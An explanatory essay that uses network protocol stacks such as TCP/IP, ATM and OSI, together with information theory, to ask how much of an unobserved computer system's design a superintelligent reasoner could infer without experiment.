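# Can a Superintelligent Agent Infer Unobserved Computer Systems Without Experiment?

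## The question and what a protocol stack is

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging data between machines, and a protocol stack is a layered set of protocols that computers use to format, address, send and acknowledge data. Engineers normally learn a stack by reading its documentation or working with machines that run it. People disagree about whether a superintelligence, an agent that reasons far better than any human, could work out by thought alone the detailed design of a computer system it had never observed. Protocol stacks suit this question well because their designers wrote down most of their choices, so one can ask how an outsider could have known each part of a design.

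Suppose strangers have built a network of computers, and a reasoner of unlimited skill must write a program that gets one message to an application on one of them. The reasoner can take as long as it likes, but once it hands the program over and someone plugs it in, only the first attempt counts. This is because a program that tries one format, checks the response and tries another is running experiments, and its eventual success would show only that the reasoner had written a good experimenter.

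### What the reasoner has to go on

The difficulty of the task depends heavily on what evidence the reasoner holds when it starts, and there are four cases to keep apart.

- No evidence: the reasoner has logic, mathematics and the wording of the assignment. Even this is not quite nothing, since the wording reveals that there are several computers and that they exchange messages.
- Indirect evidence: the reasoner has data about other things that are correlated with the target, such as the makers' other machines, their habits, or the physics of the cables they use.
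- Passive observation: the reasoner receives data from the target but cannot influence it, as when someone records the traffic on a wire.
- Experiment: the reasoner chooses an input or an intervention and records how the target responds.

People who disagree about the question often have different items on this list in mind. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, one participant ridiculed the idea that a program could discover TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, by sending random packets, saying the sun would explode first. Another, ActorNightly, agreed about blind combination but replied that an intelligent program would listen to incoming traffic and look for patterns in it. Both could be right, since one was talking about badly chosen experiments and the other mainly about passive observation. Neither was describing a program that has received nothing and sent nothing. In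 the best-known story on the subject, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a civilisation infers a great deal from a signal it can only watch, but it learns the senders' network protocols only after getting Internet access.

Some critics also think the no-evidence case misdescribes intelligence altogether. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against the idea of a "zero-knowledge" mind that starts with nothing and infers everything from almost no data. Because learning builds on earlier learning, it argues, a mind that starts from nothing must first get through a lot of data. A defender of the strong view could reply that an ideal reasoner need not learn as known minds do. The essay also gives an example that is harder to rebut, in which someone has three siblings and reveals that the first is male and the second female. No amount of intelligence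 can determine the third sibling's sex from that.

### What would count as success

"Inferring the design" can mean producing any of three things, which differ greatly in difficulty. A working equivalent is a network of the reasoner's own design that carries messages reliably, as the target does, but need not be able to communicate with the target. A compatible design can exchange messages with the target. An exact copy matches the target in every behaviour, including its errors. The strangers' network case requires a compatible design, so a working equivalent would not be enough.

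In real networks, a compatible design need not be an exact copy. *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)* (Eddy, 2022) sets out the current standard for TCP, which gives Internet applications reliable delivery. The standard requires every implementation to have some method of congestion control, which slows a sender down when the network is overloaded, but it leaves the details to other documents because many of the options do not affect basic interoperation. Two computers can therefore behave differently under load and still communicate.

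Even designing a compatible system may require knowing some of the mistakes in the systems it will communicate with. In *Requirements for Internet Hosts*, Braden (1989) collected the rules that every computer on the Internet should follow and acknowledged that most implementations of the time broke them in minor or major ways. Administrators often had to misconfigure correct systems on purpose so that they could communicate with faulty ones. Some implementers made choices that caused failures even though they had the specifications.

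A correct answer reached by luck also doesn't count as inference. The blogger titotal notes in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that a monkey at a typewriter could type the equations of Newtonian gravity without having deduced them. Similarly, a reasoner that lists a billion possible designs, one of them correct, has not inferred the design unless it has grounds for picking out the correct one.

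### One message, down the layers and back up

Suppose a mail program on computer A must deliver the words "Meet at noon" to a mail server on computer B, several networks away. On the Internet, the message passes through four layers of rules, which Braden calls the application, transport, internet and link layers.

At the application layer, the mail program writes the message in a form that mail servers accept. It passes the message as a string of bytes to the TCP software at the transport layer, which cuts the string into pieces if it is long and puts a header in front of each piece. A header is control information divided into fields, each a run of binary digits, or bits, with a particular position and meaning. The basic TCP header is 160 bits long. Its first 16 bits hold the source port and the next 16 the destination port. A port is a number that identifies one service or conversation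 on a computer, which may be running many at once. The next 32 bits hold a sequence number, which marks where the piece belongs in the whole string, and the 32 after that hold an acknowledgment number, which indicates how much data has arrived from the other computer. Other fields hold one-bit flags, a checksum and the amount of data the sending computer is ready to accept in return. Engineers call a header and its data together a segment.

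At the internet layer, software following the Internet Protocol (IP) turns the segment into a packet by putting a second header in front of it, which contains the addresses of A and B. If a packet is too large for some network on the way, IP can split it into several. At the link layer, A turns the packet into a frame by adding a third header suited to its cable or radio connection, then transmits the frame.

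The frame travels only as far as the first router, a computer that joins one network to another. The router removes the link header, reads the destination address in the IP header, and sends the packet on in a new frame. Routers keep no record of conversations and forward each packet independently, so two parts of the same message can take different routes. When the packet reaches B, the layers work in reverse order. The link software removes the last frame's header, and the IP software removes the IP header. The TCP software then verifies the checksum, puts the pieces in order, discards duplicates, and sends an acknowledgment. It uses the port number to find the mail server, which receives the bytes that A's mail program wrote.

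IP allows packets to arrive damaged, duplicated, out of order or not at all. *Because It Doesn't Have To* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, points out that a network that lost every packet would still comply with the protocol. TCP adds reliability by resending data when no acknowledgment arrives, but it can still fail and report the failure to the application.

The checksum is a good example of how exact the agreement between two computers has to be. It is a short number, computed from the contents, by which the receiver can detect damage. The sender divides the segment into 16-digit words, with the checksum field itself set to zero, and adds them up. Whenever the sum overflows 16 digits, the overflowing 1 goes back in at the right-hand end. Then the sender flips every digit of the result. With words of only four digits, 1011 plus 0110 gives 10001; the overflow goes back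 in to make 0010; flipping gives the checksum 1101. The receiver adds all three words in the same way and gets 1111 if nothing has changed. (Some combinations of errors cancel out, so a correct sum is good evidence of an undamaged segment but no proof.)

According to Eddy, the TCP checksum must cover the two IP addresses as well as the segment, even though the addresses belong to the layer below. This protects the connection against segments that arrive at the wrong place. Braden had already warned that strict layering is an imperfect model of the protocols. A reasoner that correctly worked out layering and the whole checksum procedure, but computed the checksum over the segment alone, would generally get the wrong number, and B would discard its segments.

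### How a connection opens

Besides formats, a protocol specifies what each side must send and when. Engineers describe this as a state machine, which is a list of states with rules that determine, for each state and event, what to send and which state comes next. A TCP connection has eleven states, including CLOSED, which means that no connection exists. Opening a connection takes three segments. In Eddy's example, A starts its numbering at 100 and B at 300.

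| Segment | Flags | Sequence number | Acknowledgment number | A's state afterwards | B's state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | SYN | 100 | none | SYN-SENT | SYN-RECEIVED |
| B to A | SYN and ACK | 300 | 101 | ESTABLISHED | SYN-RECEIVED |
| A to B | ACK | 101 | 301 | ESTABLISHED | ESTABLISHED |

SYN is short for "synchronize" and marks a segment that gives a starting number. ACK marks a segment whose acknowledgment number is meaningful. The acknowledgment number is always the next number its sender expects to receive. A SYN uses up one number even though it carries no data, which is why B answers 100 with 101. If the reasoner's program took A's place and acknowledged 300 instead of the required 301, B would treat this as an error, reply with a reset segment, and open no connection.

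The opening uses three segments mainly because old ones can turn up late. Suppose a SYN numbered 90, left over from an earlier attempt, reaches B before the new one. B cannot recognize it as old and replies with acknowledgment number 91. A's new SYN is numbered 100, so A detects the mismatch and sends a reset, and B goes back to waiting. When the SYN numbered 100 arrives, the opening proceeds as in the table. With only the first two segments, B could not have detected that the request was stale.

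### Bits, priors and updating

So far "bit" has not appeared, because the word has two uses. In a header it means a binary digit, a place that holds 0 or 1. In the theory of information it is a measure: one bit is the information in an answer that halves the remaining probability. Singling out one of four equally likely designs takes two bits, and one of 65,536 takes sixteen. The sex of the third sibling is worth about one bit. A binary digit delivers a full bit of information only if 0 and 1 were equally likely beforehand; a digit that the reasoner could have predicted delivers less. (When the possibilities are not equally likely, the average number of bits needed to single one out is the entropy of the distribution.)

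"Equally likely beforehand" refers to the reasoner's prior, the probabilities it gives to the possible designs before it has data from the target. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising these probabilities. The reasoner multiplies each design's current probability by the probability of the new evidence if the target had that design, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the reasoner wants to know how many binary digits an address on the strangers' network has. It considers 16, 32, 64 and 128, and gives each a probability of 1/4. It then learns that the network gives a different address to each of its 100,000 computers. Sixteen binary digits can form only 65,536 addresses, so the probability of that option drops to zero and the other three rise to 1/3. Next it learns that the makers' other machines handle numbers in blocks of 32 digits. It would expect this with probability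 0.8 if addresses had 32 digits, and with probability 0.2 if they had 64 or 128. Multiplying 1/3 by 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, then scaling the results to sum to 1, gives 2/3 for 32 digits and 1/6 for each of the others.

Both pieces of evidence were indirect, but together they raised the favourite's probability from 1/4 to 2/3. There is still a one in three chance that the favourite is wrong, and an ideal reasoner cannot reduce that chance by thinking longer, because it has already worked out everything its evidence implies. Only new evidence can change its estimate. Limited reasoners can often improve their estimates by thinking, because they have not yet worked out all the implications. The figures 0.8 and 0.2 presumably came from experience of how engineers behave, and a reasoner without that experience would have no obvious basis for choosing them.

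### What follows and what merely happens to be so

The two steps in that example rely on different kinds of truth. Sixteen binary digits cannot give 100,000 computers different addresses on any possible network, and a reasoner can know this from arithmetic without observing anything. The fact that the makers work in blocks of 32 digits is a contingent truth, meaning that it could have been otherwise. A reasoner can deduce one contingent truth from another, but logic alone cannot supply the first one.

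Electricity supplies show how much of engineering can be contingent. In *Systems design 3*, Avery (2025) recalls a physics teacher who asked how anyone had got all the world's computers to connect when countries could not agree on 50 or 60 hertz, 120 or 240 volts, or the shape of a plug. Avery answered that whenever two systems did not connect, somebody built an adapter. That fairly describes much of the Internet's history, but someone building an adapter normally has access to both systems, which the reasoner in the strangers' case lacks.

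Many features of a design follow once certain facts are given, so they are neither necessary in the way arithmetic is nor accidental. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argued that aliens would think in ways similar to ours, partly because all problem-solvers face the same limits of space, time and materials, though he called his own arguments very weak. If a network loses packets and its users need every byte to arrive, something must make up for the losses. The reasoner can derive that conditional without seeing the network, but would need further facts to know whether this network loses packets and what its makers did about it.

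TCP uses a number that its designers meant to be unpredictable to outsiders. B started from 300 in the example above, but Eddy recommends computing the starting number from a clock, the connection's addresses and ports, and a secret key, and requires that outsiders be unable to compute the part that depends on the key. Otherwise an attacker could guess the number and forge segments. Even with the complete specification of TCP, computer A cannot deduce which of about 4.3 billion possible starting numbers B will use until B sends the number in the second segment.

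## Which parts of a protocol follow from its job and which are arbitrary

Most of a protocol is easier to predict than a number chosen to be unpredictable. If packets cross several networks to reach one machine among many, each packet must carry something routers can use to direct it. A destination marker is therefore a forced feature, one that any system doing the same job under the same limits must have. Whether the marker comes before or after the sender's address is an arbitrary convention, a choice that could have been different without loss. Many choices fall in between. Engineers have a few sensible options and good reasons to prefer one, but someone equally competent might have picked another.

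A single header field can be partly determined by the protocol's job and partly arbitrary. The job may require the field and leave three or four sensible widths for it, but have no bearing on its position or on what the value 6 means in it.

### The fields of the IPv4 header

*Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981) defines version 4 of IP (IPv4). The IPv4 header has twelve fixed fields totaling 160 bits, and optional fields can follow them.

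| Field | Binary digits | Purpose | Does the job force it to exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 4 | Identifies the header format | No, but it is sensible if the format may change |
| Header length | 4 | Marks where the data begins | Only if headers vary in length |
| Type of service | 8 | Requests urgency, low delay, high throughput or high reliability | No |
| Total length | 16 | Gives the size of the packet | Only if packets vary in size and no other layer marks the end |
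| Identification | 16 | Groups the pieces of a split packet | Only if routers may split packets |
| Flags | 3 | Forbid splitting, or mark that more pieces follow | Only if routers may split packets |
| Fragment offset | 13 | Gives a piece's place in the original packet | Only if routers may split packets |
| Time to live | 8 | Limits how long a packet can circulate | Some limit, if packets can travel in loops |
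| Protocol | 8 | Identifies the software that should receive the data | Yes, if several transport protocols share IP |
| Header checksum | 16 | Detects damage to the header | No, since another layer could do the checking |
| Source address | 32 | Identifies the sender | Yes, if receivers must reply and have no other record of the sender |
| Destination address | 32 | Identifies the receiver | Yes, if routers keep no record of conversations |

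Even a destination address is needed in every packet only if the network does not set up paths in advance. Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM), which telephone companies developed to carry voice, video and data, sets up a path before any data moves. Jain explains in *ATM Networking* that each packet then carries only a short label. Each switch on the path assigns its own label to the connection, and another switch can use the same number for something else. A reasoner that did not know whether the strangers' network sets up paths in advance would not know whether its first message should be an addressed packet or a request for a path.

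Some facts about a header follow from others by arithmetic. The total length field has 16 bits, so a packet can hold up to 65,535 bytes, and the fragment offset must be able to point almost that far. But the offset shares a 16-bit space with three one-bit flags, which leaves it 13 bits, or 8,192 values. It therefore has to count in blocks of at least eight bytes, and Postel's design uses eight. If the reasoner already knew the field widths, it could work out this minimum from them alone.

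Other numbers follow partly from habit. Every computer on the network must accept packets of up to 576 bytes. Postel explains that this allows 512 bytes of data plus 64 for headers. The IP header usually takes 20 bytes and never more than 60, and the protocols above it need room too. An engineer who knew that programmers like powers of two might guess 512. The margin of 64 would be harder to guess, since 40 or 128 would also have worked.

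Postel chose the checksum method because it was simple to compute and experimental evidence indicated it was adequate, not because the protocol's job required it. He called it provisional and said that a different kind of check might replace it after further experience. The designers knew exactly what their network was for, but they still relied on trials to decide how well the checksum worked.

Some of the hardest values to guess in Postel's specification are in the optional fields. One option carries a military security level as a 16-digit binary code, and the code for Secret is 1101011110001000. Any two of the eight levels in use differ in at least eight digits, presumably so that a few damaged digits cannot turn Secret into Unclassified. A good reasoner might predict the wide separation, but it could not predict which code each level had. For most values of a neighbouring field, the specification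 only refers the reader to the Defense Intelligence Agency.

### The fields of the TCP header

TCP's ten fixed fields divide in much the same way. The two ports, the sequence number, the acknowledgment number and the checksum meet needs that follow from the job, because several programs may share one computer and segments can get lost, damaged or out of order. So does the window field, which lets a receiver with limited memory slow the sender down. The way each need is met does not follow from the job. For example, the acknowledgment number could have been the last byte received instead of the next one expected.

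The remaining fields are a data offset, four reserved bits, eight one-bit flags and an urgent pointer. The data offset marks where the header ends, and the urgent pointer marks where urgent data ends. A reliable protocol could work without an urgent pointer. The flags are in the order CWR, ECE, URG, ACK, PSH, RST, SYN, FIN. Someone who knew which eight flags TCP has, but not their order, would have 40,320 possible orders to choose from.

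A reasoner can narrow down the width of the sequence number but cannot determine it exactly. An old copy of a segment must disappear before its number is reused. IPv4's time to live field cannot exceed 255 seconds, and the long-distance lines of the 1970s carried about 50,000 bits a second. In 255 seconds, such a line carries about 1.6 million bytes. If every byte has its own number, as in TCP, the field needs at least 21 bits. That rules out 16 and leaves 24 and 32 as natural candidates, but the protocol's job gives no strong reason for TCP's choice of 32. A designer who numbered whole segments instead could have used a narrower field.

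The boundary between TCP and IP was a choice. According to Eddy, the fields of the IP header were part of TCP early in the Internet's development, and separating them made room for other transport protocols. A reasoner who correctly derived every function in both headers could still put them all in one header.

### Where three of the numbers came from

The width of the IPv4 address goes back to an estimate of how many networks there would ever be. The mailing-list thread *IPv4 address length technical design* quotes an account of the estimate by Vint Cerf, who managed the Internet program at the US defence research agency ARPA. Cerf and his colleague Bob Kahn supposed that a country might have two national networks and that perhaps 128 countries could build them. That made 256 networks, which takes eight bits. Another 24 bits allowed for 16 million computers, which seemed like a lot when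 computers were large and expensive.

By 1977 the engineers were arguing over whether addresses should have 32 bits, 128 bits or a variable length. Van Aart (2012), in *IPv4 address length technical design*, reproduces a message in which Cerf says that the debate never converged, so he chose 32 himself. He thought 128 bits wasteful, and variable lengths would have made computers spend time finding the fields in every packet. Cerf (2019), in *When did "32" bits for IP register as "not enough"?*, adds that he did not want another cycle of implementing and testing a new packet format. Braden (2016), who was in the room, recalls in *IPv10* that Cerf worried complicated addresses would scare off the Defense Department as a customer. Postel and Danny Cohen, another member of the group, had both argued for variable length.

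Cost also favoured short addresses. A participant in *IPv4 address size debate* recalls that much of the early traffic consisted of single keystrokes, each in its own packet, so that more than 95 percent of what the expensive leased lines carried was overhead. The two basic headers take 40 bytes together, and 128-bit addresses would have raised this to 64 bytes per keystroke. A reasoner could infer from such facts that the designers would want short addresses. To arrive at 32 bits, it would also need to know their estimate of two networks per country and have some idea of how patient one manager was. Cerf (2009), in *IPv4 address size debate*, adds that he regarded the project as an experiment, to be followed by a production version that nobody got round to designing. The engineers who designed a successor in the 1990s considered 64 bits and a compromise with four permitted lengths, then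 settled on 128.

ATM packets, called cells, carry 48 bytes of data each. Engineering reasons explain only why the size falls within a certain range. A digital telephone call produces eight bytes per millisecond, so a 32-byte cell takes four milliseconds to fill and a 64-byte cell takes eight. Jain reports that the European delegates to the standards committee wanted 32 bytes because the longer delay would have required echo-cancelling equipment. The Americans wanted at least 64, and the committee took the average. (Jain places the discussion in 1984; *Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM)* dates the formal definition of the cell to 1990.) Hsing, Vakil and Estes (1988), in *On cell size and header error control of asynchronous transfer mode (ATM)*, calculated that there was an optimum size but that a broad range of sizes would use the line about equally well.

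Brian Carpenter writes in *Installed base momentum* that 48 bytes was the worst possible compromise between 32 and 64 for Internet traffic, because a cell size of about 50 bytes would produce the largest number of partly empty cells. A reasoner that assumed competent engineers optimise their designs would probably have favoured 32 or 64, both powers of two, and given 48 a low probability. Knowing how committees compromise would have helped it more than knowing about networks.

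Agreement on the size of the cell did not settle the layout of its header either. *ATM Cell Format* describes an American subcommittee's version, which divided the five-byte header into a 24-bit label, eight bits of control information and an eight-bit checksum. The international standard, ITU-T's *B-ISDN ATM Layer Specification* (1991), has separate fields for flow control, routing, payload type, loss priority and error control. Even people who were trying to agree therefore produced at least two layouts for the same five bytes.

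Assigned numbers have even less to do with engineering. Mail servers listen on port 25, though 24 would work just as well. A packet that contains a TCP segment has 6 in its protocol field. Postel's specification does not list the protocol numbers but refers to a separate document called "Assigned Numbers", which the Internet's administrators could extend without changing the design. Many of the oldest services have odd port numbers for a historical reason. The network's earlier protocol could send data only one way over a connection, so each service needed a pair of numbers.

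### Stacks that other groups built

One way to test a claim that a protocol's job forces some feature is to compare stacks by different makers. Xerox built Xerox Network Systems (XNS), IBM built Systems Network Architecture (SNA), Digital Equipment Corporation built DECnet, and Apple built AppleTalk. International standards bodies designed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) as a common stack. The table below uses the fourth version of DECnet and the variant of OSI that, like IP, sends each packet independently.

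| Stack | Length of a machine's address, in binary digits | Address that comes first | What stops a packet circulating forever | What sequence numbers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP (version 4) | 32 | Source | A limit that routers count down | Bytes |
| XNS | 80 | Destination | A count of routers passed | Packets |
| AppleTalk | 24 | Destination | A count of routers passed | Bytes, in its stream protocol |
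| DECnet | 16 | Destination | A count of routers passed | Segments |
| OSI | Variable, up to 160 | Destination | A limit that routers count down | Packets |
| SNA | 16 at first, longer later | Destination | Routes laid down in advance | Messages |

All six stacks divide the work into layers, identify the destination in the header, and number the data so that the receiver can detect gaps. All six also either limit how long a packet can circulate or fix its route beforehand. These are roughly the features the earlier analysis would predict, which is some evidence that the analysis is sound. No two stacks in the table have the same address format, and they differ in what they number.

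Inferring the order of the addresses from similar protocols can give the wrong answer. Five of the six stacks put the destination first, as does Ethernet, the most common link layer. This order has a practical advantage, because a router can begin to look up the route before the rest of the header arrives. A reasoner who had studied everything except TCP/IP would have been very confident that IPv4 also put the destination first, when in fact it puts the source first.

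How much the agreement proves depends on whether the designers worked independently, and many did not. Researchers from Xerox took part in the early discussions of TCP, and AppleTalk's packet format borrows from XNS. The OSI protocol in the table came after IP and resembles it closely, and Digital later moved DECnet to OSI protocols. Braden notes that OSI adopted the variable-length addresses that Cerf had turned down, and that the Internet's governing board later suggested that the Internet consider adapting OSI's protocols. The agreement among the six stacks is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent designs would be. IBM's designers worked most independently of the others, and their stack differs most. However, SNA originally connected terminals to mainframes, so the difference may come from its job as much as from its designers' independence.

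Survivorship also affects the comparison. Jain attributes TCP/IP's victory over OSI partly to its developers' practice of building protocols before standardizing them, while the OSI committees tried to include every feature that any application might want. People may therefore have found the features common to successful stacks by trial and error, which does not show that those features could have been deduced.

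### Counting a small design space

The arbitrary part of a protocol is large enough to defeat guessing even when one counts only a little of it. The design space is the set of all designs the target might have, given what the reasoner knows. Suppose the reasoner already knows all twelve fixed fields of the IPv4 header, with their exact widths and meanings, and wants to send mail over Ethernet. It lacks four things:

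- the order of the twelve fields, which has 12! = 479,001,600 possibilities, or 28.8 bits;
- the 16-digit type code that marks an Ethernet frame as containing an IP packet, with 65,536 possibilities;
- the eight-digit protocol number for TCP, with 256;
- the 16-digit port number of the mail server, with 65,536.

Multiplying these gives about 5 × 10^20 combinations, or 68.8 bits if all are equally likely. They are not equally likely, which changes how much information the reasoner needs. The count leaves out the field widths, the checksum method, the whole TCP header and the language that mail servers use.

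A sensible reasoner could set aside most of the 479 million orders by making two plausible assumptions. The first is that 32-digit fields start at multiples of 32, 16-digit fields at multiples of 16, and so on down, because computers handle data most easily when a field does not straddle a natural boundary in memory. Only 691,200 orders satisfy this. The second is that the version field probably comes first, because a receiver has to know the version before it can interpret anything else. That leaves 17,280 orders, including the real one. Together the assumptions remove more than 99.99 percent of the orders, but identifying the right one still takes about 14 bits, and all four unknowns together still allow about 2 × 10^16 combinations.

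Even those assumptions are open to dispute. One engineer in *IPv4 address size debate* pointed out that the Ethernet header is 112 bits long, so an IP header behind it would not have started on a 32-bit boundary anyway. Cerf (2009) said this was irrelevant because the Ethernet header was gone by the time IP software handled the packet. Both had worked with real networks, and a reasoner without that experience would have to decide between them by thought alone.

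### The objection to counting arguments

Arguments that something is impossible because there are too many possibilities have often been wrong. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges describes a common creationist argument that evolution could not have found working proteins because they are such a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The argument fails because evolution does not draw proteins at random. It modifies proteins that already work, and these tend to resemble other working proteins. The proteins with which human eyes detect red and green are about 96 percent similar, so evolution is much more likely to reach the green one by mutating the red one than by starting from scratch.

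Gyges finds the same mistake in a 2024 paper by van Rooij and colleagues, who argued that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, partly because a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. Gyges replies that the same reasoning would rule out phone autocorrect, which works without checking every possible text. Engineers likewise design processors without trying every arrangement of transistors. On this view, having 5 × 10^20 combinations does not make a problem infeasible, since a superintelligence would use the problem's structure to ignore almost all of them.

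This is correct if the goal is to find some working equivalent. A reasoner designing its own network can simulate lost packets, check whether messages get through, and improve the design step by step without touching a real machine. The size of the design space is no obstacle, because so many of the possible designs are acceptable. For example, all 479,001,600 orders of the IPv4 fields will carry messages if both ends use the same one, though some will be slightly slower to process.

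Only one of those orders is compatible with the strangers' network. Simulation cannot identify it, because the orders perform almost equally well and the slight differences between them did not determine which one the strangers adopted. The reasoner also cannot find it by gradual improvement, because a nearly correct guess does not partly work. A message meant for port 25 but sent to port 24 does not reach the intended service. If the reasoner swaps two header fields, the receiving software will usually misread a length, a code or an address, and will discard the packet or send it to the wrong place. Evolution also had feedback from the world in every generation as it found its proteins, whereas the reasoner here gets one attempt and no feedback beforehand.

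Real receivers tolerate some deviations, which reduces the number of things a compatible design has to get right. This does not help with the four unknowns in the count, because a receiver can only tolerate deviations in a message that has reached it in a form it can parse. Avery credits much of the Internet's success to Postel's advice to be conservative in what one sends and liberal in what one accepts, and describes how web browsers handle badly written pages by guessing what the author meant. TCP receivers must similarly skip most options they do not recognize and ignore reserved digits they cannot interpret. The sender may also choose some values freely, such as its own source port, which further reduces what a design has to get right.

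Gyges's observation that working designs resemble one another also applies to the strangers' case, provided the reasoner has seen some related designs. For the mail port, a reasoner who knew that early Internet services mostly had odd port numbers, and that administrators at first kept such numbers below 256, could cut 65,536 candidates to 128. This supplies nine of the sixteen bits, all from the history of one group of engineers. A guess among the remaining 128 ports would still be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

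## How much information it takes to single out one design

The four unknowns in the strangers' network have 5 × 10^20 possible combinations, so identifying the right one takes at most 68.8 bits of information on average. The more unequal the probabilities a reasoner assigns to those combinations, the fewer bits it needs.

### Entropy

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages, partly for practical reasons. Adding one relay, a switch with two positions, to a bank of relays doubles the number of states the bank can be in, and engineers would like to count this as one more unit of storage. The base-2 logarithm counts it this way because it rises by 1 whenever the number of possibilities doubles.

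The same logarithm gives the number of yes-or-no answers a reasoner needs to single out a design. Twenty answers have 2^20 possible combinations, or about a million. If there are more designs than that, at least two of them will produce the same twenty answers, and the reasoner cannot tell them apart. With N equally likely designs, it therefore needs log2 N bits. It can get them by asking log2 N questions, rounded up to a whole number, if each question splits the remaining designs as evenly as possible.

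When the designs are not equally likely, finding out that the true one had probability p delivers log2(1/p) bits, so an expected answer delivers little and a surprising one a lot. Entropy is the average of this quantity over all the designs, with each design weighted by its probability:

H = sum over all designs of p × log2(1/p)

In the earlier example about address widths, the reasoner started with four equally likely widths, which is an entropy of 2 bits. The number of computers on the network reduced the entropy to 1.58 bits, and the makers' habit of working in blocks of 32 reduced it by another third of a bit, to 1.25. The reasoner then gave a probability of 2/3 to 32 digits and 1/6 each to 64 and 128. Learning that the width was 32 would provide 0.58 bits, and learning that it was 64, or that it was 128, would provide 2.58. The entropy of 1.25 bits is the average of these amounts, weighted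 by probability.

### The chance of a hit without evidence

Entropy measures how much information the reasoner lacks on average, which is different from its chance of submitting exactly the right design. If the reasoner has no evidence, that chance is at most the prior probability of the most likely design. Its choice, whether calculated or random, cannot depend on which design is the true one. Its chance of success is therefore an average of the designs' prior probabilities, weighted by how often it would pick each design, and this average cannot exceed the largest of those probabilities.

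An unlimited reasoner can identify the most likely design more reliably than a person could, but it cannot make that design more likely. If it only needs to find a compatible design, its maximum chance of success is somewhat higher, because the probabilities of all the designs its program could communicate with add up.

A guess can have a good chance of being right even when entropy is high. Suppose one design has a probability of 1/2 and the remaining probability is spread evenly over 2^60 alternatives. The entropy is 31 bits, but guessing the most likely design is right half the time. With 2^31 equally likely designs, the entropy is also 31 bits, but a guess is right only about once in two billion attempts. A large number of bits therefore shows that guessing will fail only if no single design is much more likely than the rest.

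### What computation can add to evidence

Most reasoners have some evidence and can compute from it for as long as they like. The limit on what this achieves depends on how much the evidence E reveals about the target X. Mutual information, written I(X;E), measures this as the average amount by which learning E lowers the entropy of X.

Evidence reduces uncertainty only on average, and a particular piece of evidence can leave the reasoner less certain than before. This example is adapted from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*. Two engineers each wanted an optional header field with probability 1/2, independently, and the field exists if either of them wanted it. The probability that it exists is therefore 3/4, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If the reasoner learns that the first engineer did not want the field, its existence depends only on the second engineer, and the entropy rises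 to 1 bit. If the reasoner learns that the first engineer did want it, the entropy falls to zero. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the average entropy after asking about the first engineer is 0.5 bits, a reduction of about 0.31 bits.

By the data-processing inequality, whatever a reasoner computes from E carries no more information about X than E does. If Z is the result of the computation, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;E). The computation can be any length and can use random numbers, as long as they have no connection with the target. MIT OpenCourseWare gives a short proof.

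1. Consider how much information E and Z together carry about X. One can add this up in either order: take what one of them gives, then add whatever the other contributes to someone who already has the first.
2. Starting with E, the total is I(X;E) plus the contribution of Z. That contribution is zero, because the reasoner computed Z from E alone, and anyone who already has E learns nothing further about X from Z.
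3. Starting with Z, the total is I(X;Z) plus the contribution of E. That contribution may be zero but cannot be negative, because extra evidence never raises entropy on average.
4. Both totals measure the same thing, so I(X;E) equals I(X;Z) plus an amount that is zero or more.

In her lectures on information theory, Yao Xie summarized the data processing inequality as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." Second-hand evidence loses even more information. If an informant relays a yes-or-no answer but randomly reverses it a tenth of the time, a sharper version of the inequality implies that the reasoner keeps at most 64 percent of the information the original answer gave about the target.

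A superintelligence's prior is better than a person's for a particular target only if it gives more probability to the true design, and there has to be some reason why it does. If the reasoner's makers trained it on engineering manuals, the manuals are evidence and count as part of E. If nothing connected the prior to the target, a good match is luck, and the same prior would have been bad for some other target.

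Intelligence can still make a large difference within the limit set by the inequality, because most reasoners infer much less from their evidence than it contains. *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (Tegmark, 1996) uses the example of the Mandelbrot set, a shape with endlessly intricate edges. One sentence defines the set, although a picture of it seems to contain a huge amount of information. It consists of every number c for which the results stay within bounds when one starts from zero and repeatedly squares and adds c. In information theory, that sentence contains the whole picture, even though most people who read it could not draw the outline. A faster reasoner could draw all of it without learning anything new about the world. Similarly, a reasoner could work out from the field widths of the IPv4 header alone that fragment offsets count in blocks of at least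 eight bytes.

The chance of a correct guess depends on which choices the evidence settles as well as how much information it contains, so an estimate of the evidence's value has to include both. Fano's inequality, presented in *Channel Coding Converse* (Venkataramanan, 2015), limits that chance. When N designs are equally likely beforehand, the chance of naming the right one is at most (I + 1) / log2 N, where I is the mutual information between the evidence and the design. The strangers' network takes 68.8 bits to specify, so 30 bits of evidence would allow a success rate of at most 45 percent. A source that supplied the complete specification about 43 percent of the time, and otherwise nothing, would come close to that limit. But evidence that always settled the same 30 bits and gave no information about the rest would leave 38.8 bits open, and a guess would succeed about once in 500 billion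 attempts.

### Choices that all have to be right

A reasoner with experience of other networks might guess each of the makers' choices correctly 90 percent of the time. If the choices are independent and a compatible design requires getting all of them right, the chance of success shrinks with each additional choice. It is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, for 20 choices and about 7 in 10 billion for 200.

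| Chance of guessing each choice correctly | All 20 choices right | All 200 choices right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 in 10 billion |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

Suppose each of the 200 choices has two options. A reasoner with no idea about any of them is missing 200 bits of information, while the reasoner that is right 90 percent of the time is missing only 94. Experience has given it more than half the information. On average it gets 180 choices right, but it can't tell which 20 are wrong. To have an even chance of getting all 200 right, it would have to be right about 99.65 percent of the time on each.

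Real design choices are rarely independent. If a machine handles numbers in blocks of 32 digits, that affects its addresses, sequence numbers and field alignment. The total entropy of a set of choices equals the sum of their separate entropies if the choices are independent, and is lower otherwise. If the 200 choices came in ten groups, each settled by a single decision, the reasoner would have to guess only ten decisions. With a 90 percent chance of guessing each one correctly, it would get all 200 choices right 35 percent of the time.

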